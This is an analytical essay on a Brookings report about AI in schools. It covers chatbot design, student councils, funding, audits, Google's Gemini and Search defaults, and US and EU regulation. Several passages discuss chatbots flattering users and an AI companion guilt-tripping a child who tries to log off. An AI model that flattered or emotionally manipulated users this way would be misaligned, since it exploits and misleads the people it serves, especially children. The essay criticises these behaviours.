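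The effect of a moratorium may be limited, because schools can restrict AI in lessons but not at home. It could even end supervised use while students continue to use AI unsupervised for homework. A moratorium would do more good if schools used the year to change what they assign and grade.

Casap raises the opposite worry in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an opinion piece from October 2026, where he argues that blanket bans could deprive children of early help with reading. His example is New Mexico, where state officials have defended an AI reading test made by Amira Learning. A test for a whole class doesn't obviously fit any of the exceptions Winthrop lists, even if only the teacher sees the results. Anyone drafting a moratorium would have to decide whether reading aloud to a program counts as using AI.

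### Student AI councils

The March brief proposed student AI councils, and Brookings developed the idea in August. Brookings' *Enhancing student agency through school AI councils* (2026) gives such a council five jobs: helping teachers redesign assignments, testing AI tools, leading discussions about AI, helping to write school policy and advising on purchases. In the interview *We're Raising the First AI Generation. They're Pushing Back*, Winthrop recommends that every school have a council with real influence.

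The clearest example of students acting on Brookings' warnings comes from Study Hall School in Lucknow, India. Students there formed an AI task force after the school's founder, Urvashi Sahni, also a Brookings fellow, taught them about cognitive offloading. They researched AI's benefits and risks, wrote guidelines for responsible use and now help shape school policy. Brookings doesn't report whether AI use or learning has changed at the school. In Austin, Texas, students have proposed a 12-member council to their district, but it hasn't been created yet.

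Students can do this kind of work. In July 2026, 98 high school students from all 50 states spent three days in Boston drafting a national framework for AI in schools (Langreo, 2026, *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework. Here's What It Includes*). They reached conclusions similar to those of Brookings, which wasn't one of the event's hosts. The students emphasized human relationships and protecting the learning process.

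The main danger is that a council will have no power. Brookings warns of this and adds that students in richer schools are more likely to get a say in important decisions, while those in poorer schools often plan dances. Students who use AI just to get through their homework are also unlikely to volunteer for a committee on AI policy. A school could choose some members by lot, as courts do with jurors, and would then hear from a few of these students.

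### Secondary schools in California

Brookings returned to its first and largest recommendation on November 30, 2026, in *Redesigning California's education systems for an AI world*. It proposes four "moves" for the state and argues that redesigning secondary schools is essential to preparing students for a world with AI. It applies the January report's argument about outdated schooling to one state, whose officials could act on it.

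California's schools are poorly prepared to do this quickly. *Artificial Intelligence, Learning, and the Future of California Schools*, a research brief from Getting Down to Facts, finds that using AI well requires stronger guidance, training, data protection and capacity than most schools in the state have. These schools are already making decisions about privacy, cheating and purchases with little shared support.

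California has a pilot program for redesigning middle and high schools. According to the UCLA Center for Community Schooling's *California's Bold Bet on Student Thriving Through Secondary School Redesign*, the program directs more than $9 million to 14 nonprofit and district networks working in nearly 70 districts. That comes to about $130,000 per district, roughly the cost of employing one teacher for a year.

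## What the report asks of governments and technology companies

Schools can't change how ChatGPT answers a 14-year-old at home. Seven of the twelve recommendations are mainly for the people who build, fund, regulate or buy AI. In their March 2026 brief, Burns and colleagues describe what these people should do, but seldom how to check whether they have done it. The last column of the table suggests a check for each recommendation.

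| Recommendation | Who would act | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Design tools with their users | Companies, with teachers, students and parents; governments as funders | Companies publish what teachers asked for and what they changed |
| 3. Tools that teach, not tell | Companies with products for students | Testers pose as students and count how often they get a full answer |
| 4. Research | Researchers, funders and governments | Researchers register studies in advance and publish every result |
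| 8. Finance | Governments, funders and companies | Funders pay only for connected schools or verified learning |
| 9. Design that doesn't exploit engagement | Companies, investors and governments | Testers open accounts as children and try to log off |
| 10. Regulation | Governments | Independent auditors publish their findings |
| 11. Procurement | School systems | Districts publish what data each product collects |

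### Designing tools with teachers

Teachers told the Brookings team, "AI is being done to us, not with us". Burns and colleagues want companies to involve teachers, students and parents while they are still deciding what to build. Their main example is the Netherlands' National Education Lab AI (NOLAI) at Radboud University, which the Dutch government is funding from 2022 to 2032. At NOLAI, teachers, school leaders, researchers and companies agree on a question, develop a prototype and test it in schools, and academics evaluate the results.

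Suppose a teacher can't tell which of her pupils are guessing at fractions. In a hub like this, she would help decide what the software should show her, then try a prototype with her class. Researchers would check whether it correctly identified the pupils who were guessing. In an ordinary consultation, a company would show her a finished product and ask what she thought.

The academics' role matters because a company has little reason to publish a test that its own product failed. But the arrangement is promising rather than proven, since the brief gives no results from NOLAI's first three years. NOLAI also has little influence over general-purpose chatbots, because it develops tools for schools.

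The brief's American example is weaker because training teachers to use AI products is different from letting them shape those products. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic pledged $23 million to the American Federation of Teachers for a National Academy for AI Instruction, which will train teachers to use AI, including the sponsors' products.

Burns and colleagues also want support for languages that the big models handle badly. Ghana NLP, for instance, adapted a version of Google's BERT model to Twi, a major Ghanaian language. BERT analyzes text but doesn't hold conversations, so the Twi version is groundwork for later tools, such as a tutor.

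### One question, three replies

Recommendation 3 is for AI that teaches students instead of just giving them answers. Suppose a jacket costs $60 after a 25 percent discount, and a student asks a chatbot for the original price. The chatbot could reply in any of these ways.

| Reply | What the chatbot writes | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | "It cost $80." | Copy the number |
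| Telling with an explanation | "$60 is 75% of the old price, and 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80. It cost $80." | Follow the steps, or copy the last number |
| Teaching | "The store took off a quarter. Draw a bar in four equal parts. How many parts does the $60 fill?" | See that $60 fills three parts, so each is $20 and the whole bar is $80 |

Many students would add 25 percent to $60 and answer $75. A chatbot that teaches could then ask the student to take 25 percent off $75. She would get $56.25 instead of $60 and discover the mistake herself.

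One of the brief's examples belongs in the middle row. A math program adds 15 and 27 and explains that it first worked out 15 + 20 = 35 and then 35 + 7 = 42. Burns and colleagues value this explanation because the student can check the reasoning. It is better than giving only the answer, but the program has still done the addition. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial also showed its working, and students copied the answers.

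Two other designs in the brief are closer to teaching. One gives information in small steps as the student progresses. The other makes the student think before she gets help, for example by having her name three weaknesses in her essay before the program comments on it. She could type "grammar, spelling, commas" without rereading the essay, so the program would also need a way to judge her answer.

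To check whether a tool tells students the answer, testers could give it 200 textbook problems, ask for each answer up to five times, and count how often it gives a full solution. They could easily repeat this for every new version. A low count wouldn't show that students learn from the tool, because measuring learning requires testing them without AI.

### Less flattery, more disagreement

Burns and colleagues also propose "antagonistic" AI as an alternative to today's sycophantic chatbots. Developers would train it to challenge, criticize and productively disagree with its users.

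If a student argues that her town should ban cars from the center because everyone would be healthier, a sycophantic chatbot praises her strong opening. An antagonistic one makes her work more on her own argument by asking how people who can't walk far would reach the doctor, and what evidence she has that people would be healthier.

"Antagonistic" is an unfortunate name. A chatbot that objects to everything is as uninformative as one that praises everything, because its reaction doesn't depend on what the student wrote. It might also talk the student out of a correct answer. And it shouldn't argue with a child who writes that she wants to hurt herself, because she needs help from an adult.

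To test whether a tool gives useful criticism or just disagrees, teachers could write 100 sound arguments and 100 with a clear flaw. A good tool would object to most of the flawed arguments and few of the sound ones. A tool that objected to 95 of the flawed and 90 of the sound would just disagree with almost everything. The brief doesn't report a trial of whether students learn more from this kind of tool, and says only that it "may" be particularly beneficial in education.

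### Research and money

Recommendation 4 calls for researchers and funders to produce more studies, some lasting years, of risks, benefits, teachers and poorer school systems. Its boldest suggestion is that governments consider medicine-style testing for AI that nearly all students use, with trials, published risks and benefits, and warning labels.

A drug keeps the same formula, but a company may replace the model behind a chatbot before a two-year trial is over. Some harms don't depend on the model, though. Students can copy answers from any chatbot that provides them, so a label about copying would stay accurate. Burns and colleagues also suggest continuous monitoring, which would show whether a new version needed a new warning.

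For emotional harm, where randomized trials may be impossible, the report recommends the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether a link is causal. The criteria include whether the exposure came before the harm, whether more exposure goes with more harm, and whether different studies agree. The Ontario survey of emotional support from AI can't show which came first, because its team questioned each student only once.

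Recommendation 8 is about funding AI where schools have little money. South Africa requires internet providers to give schools a discount of at least 50 percent, and recent buyers of radio spectrum must connect more than 18,500 public schools. A government can count the schools that have been connected, but that count doesn't show whether students have learned anything.

Results-based financing deals with that problem by paying for measured learning. In Sierra Leone, an $18 million program covering 325 primary schools pays its partners only when independent evaluators verify gains in reading and math. It isn't an AI program, though some partners coach teachers through WhatsApp. The same contract would suit an AI tutor well, because a company that believed in its product could accept those terms.

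Burns and colleagues are more cautious about gifts from technology companies. They mention Google's $1 billion commitment to AI education, research and training in the United States, and warn against letting such partnerships become "customer capture strategies".

### Who gains from a long conversation?

In recommendation 9, Burns and colleagues ask investors to stop judging children's products by how long children spend on them. Social media companies earned $11 billion in 2022 from advertisements to under-18s. Products without advertising can also be judged by time spent. The head of one education company reported that AI had nearly halved the time teachers needed for administrative reports, and the company's board then criticized the decline in engagement.

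The brief asks governments to set safety standards and offers a code from the 5Rights Foundation as a model. Under that code, for example, an AI system would have to suit the child's age and give children an easy way to reach a person with a complaint. The brief also asks companies to test their products before release, including by having specialists attack them to find weaknesses.

Unlike social media companies, chatbot companies pay to generate every reply, so a subscriber who talks all evening may be less profitable than one who asks two questions. But free users who become attached may pay later, and investors like a large number of regular users.

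A company that made its chatbot less agreeable could lose teenagers to a competitor that didn't. Adults in the Stanford experiments trusted flattering chatbots more, and Estonian students gave poor ratings to a version of ChatGPT meant to support their reasoning. This risk is a good argument for rules that bind every company at once.

School contracts remove part of the incentive because the company doesn't need to sell the student's attention. Google says its core school services carry no ads and that it never uses data from school accounts to personalize ads. This doesn't cover any personal account the student may also have.

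### Audits, liability and contracts

In recommendation 10, Burns and colleagues offer governments several options for regulation, including independent audits against minimum safety standards. They suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could oversee the audits in the United States. The federal government could then refuse to fund unaudited tools, or give extra money to districts that buy audited ones.

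Another recommendation is a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Suppose an AI companion tells a girl who wants to log off that it will be lonely without her. An auditor would catch this before release only by trying to log off. Under a duty of care, the company could be liable even if no rule mentioned such messages, but a case would come after the harm. Audits and a duty of care therefore work best together.

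The duty of care fits emotional harm much better than harm to learning. The brief's examples include compulsive use, anxiety, depression and eating disorders. A family would find it very hard to prove that their son argues badly because ChatGPT wrote his essays, especially since he chose to have it write them.

Recommendation 11 is for school systems, which can refuse to buy products that don't protect students. The brief lists eight criteria for purchases. Seven are mostly about data, such as collecting no more than the product needs and letting the school delete it. The other is about safety features, including alerts when a teenager is in acute distress. Surprisingly, none of the eight is about whether students learn, though that is the report's main concern.

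The brief recommends four outside checklists and certifications, two of which include evidence of effectiveness among their criteria. A third comes from Imagine Learning, which sells educational software and so has an interest in what schools look for.

The report's most practical advice is to audit every digital tool a school system already uses and record what data each one collects. Burns and colleagues call this a "no regret" action because the audit would be useful after a data breach even if all their fears about AI proved wrong.

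### Learning modes and age limits

By late 2026, companies had met some of these requests, though often with features released before the report. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google introduced Guided Learning in its chatbot, Gemini, a week later. Google's *AI and learning* describes Guided Learning as helping people "unearth the answer instead of just giving it away".

This is close to recommendation 3, except that users choose the mode, so a student who wants to finish her homework quickly can choose the ordinary chatbot. Google's *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* describes activities that would give teachers more control by letting them see how each student works with the material and lock students' Chromebook screens to a tool containing approved sources. This would help during lessons but not at home.

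Age limits differ widely between companies. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports the limits as of September 2026.

| Company | Students' access |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini for all ages through school accounts, if the district allows it |
| Microsoft | Copilot from age 13, after a district administrator turns it on |
| OpenAI | A teen version of ChatGPT on personal accounts; the free workspace for teachers excludes students |
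| Anthropic | None for minors; its classroom product is for teachers only |

Suiting a product to a child's age is harder than setting an age limit. Jiang cites a January 2026 report in which Common Sense Media found that Gemini gave a kindergartner and a high school senior rather similar replies on topics such as emotional support. Under the 5Rights code, this is a failure even if both children were old enough to have an account.

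### Google's on/off switch

In August 2026, Google opened the Gemini tab in Google Classroom to students of all ages in districts that had already allowed Gemini or a related tool. The company had announced the plan in June, but schools complained that they had no time to vet it. Its policy for teenagers was stricter in 2024, when Google promised that Gemini would stay off until a school's administrators turned it on.

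On November 3, Google announced a return to that principle. Gemini, related classroom tools and Google Search would be off for school students until administrators enabled them. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Google will cut off search access for students* that schools rejecting AI would lose Search as well. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using its search monopoly "to coerce schools into adopting AI".

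Google then explained that schools could enable Search without Gemini. But Search has its own AI features, and Google didn't offer a version without them, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), an article from the New York news site Fingerlakes1.com. TechRadar used Google's reason, *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*, as its headline.

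| What a school might want | Does Google plan to offer it? |
|---|---|
| Neither Gemini nor Search | Yes, this is the default |
| Search with AI answers, but no Gemini chatbot | Yes |
| Both | Yes |
| Search without AI answers | No |

A school with an AI moratorium would probably want the missing option most, because AI in Search can do homework as well as a separate chatbot can. In a test by Common Sense Media, Google's AI search features completed all 180 homework assignments they were given.

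Schools that enable Search will be able to choose between the consumer version and one with Guided Learning, according to a news report quoted in *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026). The Guided Learning version could be a reasonable compromise if it does withhold answers. Someone should test it on the same 180 assignments before schools rely on it.

Turning Google's AI tools off by default is an improvement because a school has to decide before its students get a chatbot. But schools that have built their lessons around Google's products can't easily leave, which is the kind of capture the Brookings brief warned about. According to AFP's *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (2026), the controls will start in the United States and then spread worldwide, but Google hadn't set a date. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to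 say no to AI*, expects the change next year.

### US federal policy and state laws

The federal government has done more to promote AI in schools than to restrict it. An April 2025 executive order created a White House task force on AI education and a national student competition. That July, the Department of Education told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI for teaching materials and tutoring, as long as they followed existing law. Neither document set up the independent audits that Brookings later proposed.

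The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI, while Congress had not created a federal framework by January 2026, as NPR reported. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. But he exempted child safety laws and states' own purchases of AI from the proposed legislation. These two areas matter most for recommendations 9 to 11, so states still had room to act on them.

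California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell her she is talking to AI and remind her at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take measures against sexually explicit content. New York's companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

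Three hours is a long time for a child to talk to a chatbot, and a duty that applies only to known minors gives a company a reason not to find out users' ages. Vermont's law, which takes effect in January 2027, goes further. Burns and colleagues cite its ban on using personal data or product designs in ways that lead to compulsive use or predictable emotional harm.

The main federal privacy law for children, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, covers only those under 13. Under rules that companies had to follow by April 2026, a company needs separate parental consent before it shares a child's data for purposes that aren't integral to the service, and it may not keep the data indefinitely. The Brookings brief counts everyone under 18 as a minor, but a 14-year-old who tells an AI companion about her parents' divorce has none of these protections.

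States have also begun to regulate schools' use of AI. Since the summer of 2026, Ohio has required every district to have an AI policy that specifies when teachers and students may use it, according to Jiang.

### The EU AI Act

The Brookings brief recommends the European Union's AI Act as a model. The Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI and bans a few. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that infers students' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans AI that exploits children's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm.

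In education, the "high-risk" category covers AI that decides admissions, evaluates what students have learned, assigns them to a level of education or monitors tests for cheating. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. These requirements were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Mills in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The requirement that companies tell users when they are dealing with AI was not postponed and has applied since August 2, 2026.

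The Act's education rules don't closely match the Brookings report's concerns. A tutoring program that evaluates a student's answers and uses the results to steer her lessons may count as high-risk, while a general-purpose chatbot that writes her essay at home does not. The strictest requirements could therefore apply to the narrow uses the report supports rather than the broad uses it warns about. One reason for the stricter rules is that a wrong grade from a machine can keep a student out of university, and she didn't choose to let it grade her. But a country that copied the Act would still need other rules for homework chatbots and AI companions.

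The 2026 amendments also banned "nudifier" apps, according to the title of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. These apps make fake nude pictures of real people, which is already a problem in many schools.

### Chatbots that schools don't buy

School districts can negotiate over the AI tutors they buy, but not over the apps on students' phones. Michael Martin, a high school principal in Ohio, says nearly all of his students can already use Gemini on their smartphones. The teen version of ChatGPT also runs on personal accounts, so school administrators cannot switch it off.

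Laws can cover these products because a duty of care applies no matter who pays for them. But rules for children work only if a company knows which users are children. A 12-year-old can type in a false birth date, and checking everyone's identity documents would mean collecting sensitive data from millions of adults. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by requiring safe default settings for all users and letting adults change them. For example, messages pleading with a user to stay would be off in AI companions unless an adult turned them on.

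Homework is a harder problem, because many adults want a chatbot to write whole letters and reports for them, and no default setting would suit both those adults and a ninth-grader. Even with good laws, schools would need to have students do some of their writing in class.

### The cost of strict rules

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes to it were largely cosmetic and only bought time.

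The European Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each of certain high-risk systems, according to Mills in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026). A cost of €32,000 would come to €800 per school for a company that supplies 40 schools, but about €3 for one that supplies 10,000, so fixed costs favor large suppliers. The paperwork could also delay a good reading tool for dyslexic children by a year.

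Governments can reduce this disadvantage without dropping the rules. The EU has simplified some duties for smaller organizations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. A government could also pay for the audit of a small company's first product. If every district accepted the same audit, it might save these companies money, because they may now have to answer a different privacy questionnaire for each customer.

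Weak rules don't guarantee competition either. Google became the dominant supplier of technology to American schools when no AI audits were required. If districts could easily move their lessons and student records to another supplier, a small company with a better product would have more of a chance, and a threat to withdraw Search would matter less. The brief's purchasing criteria include the school's right to own and delete its data. A right to export that data in a format other products can read would be a useful addition.
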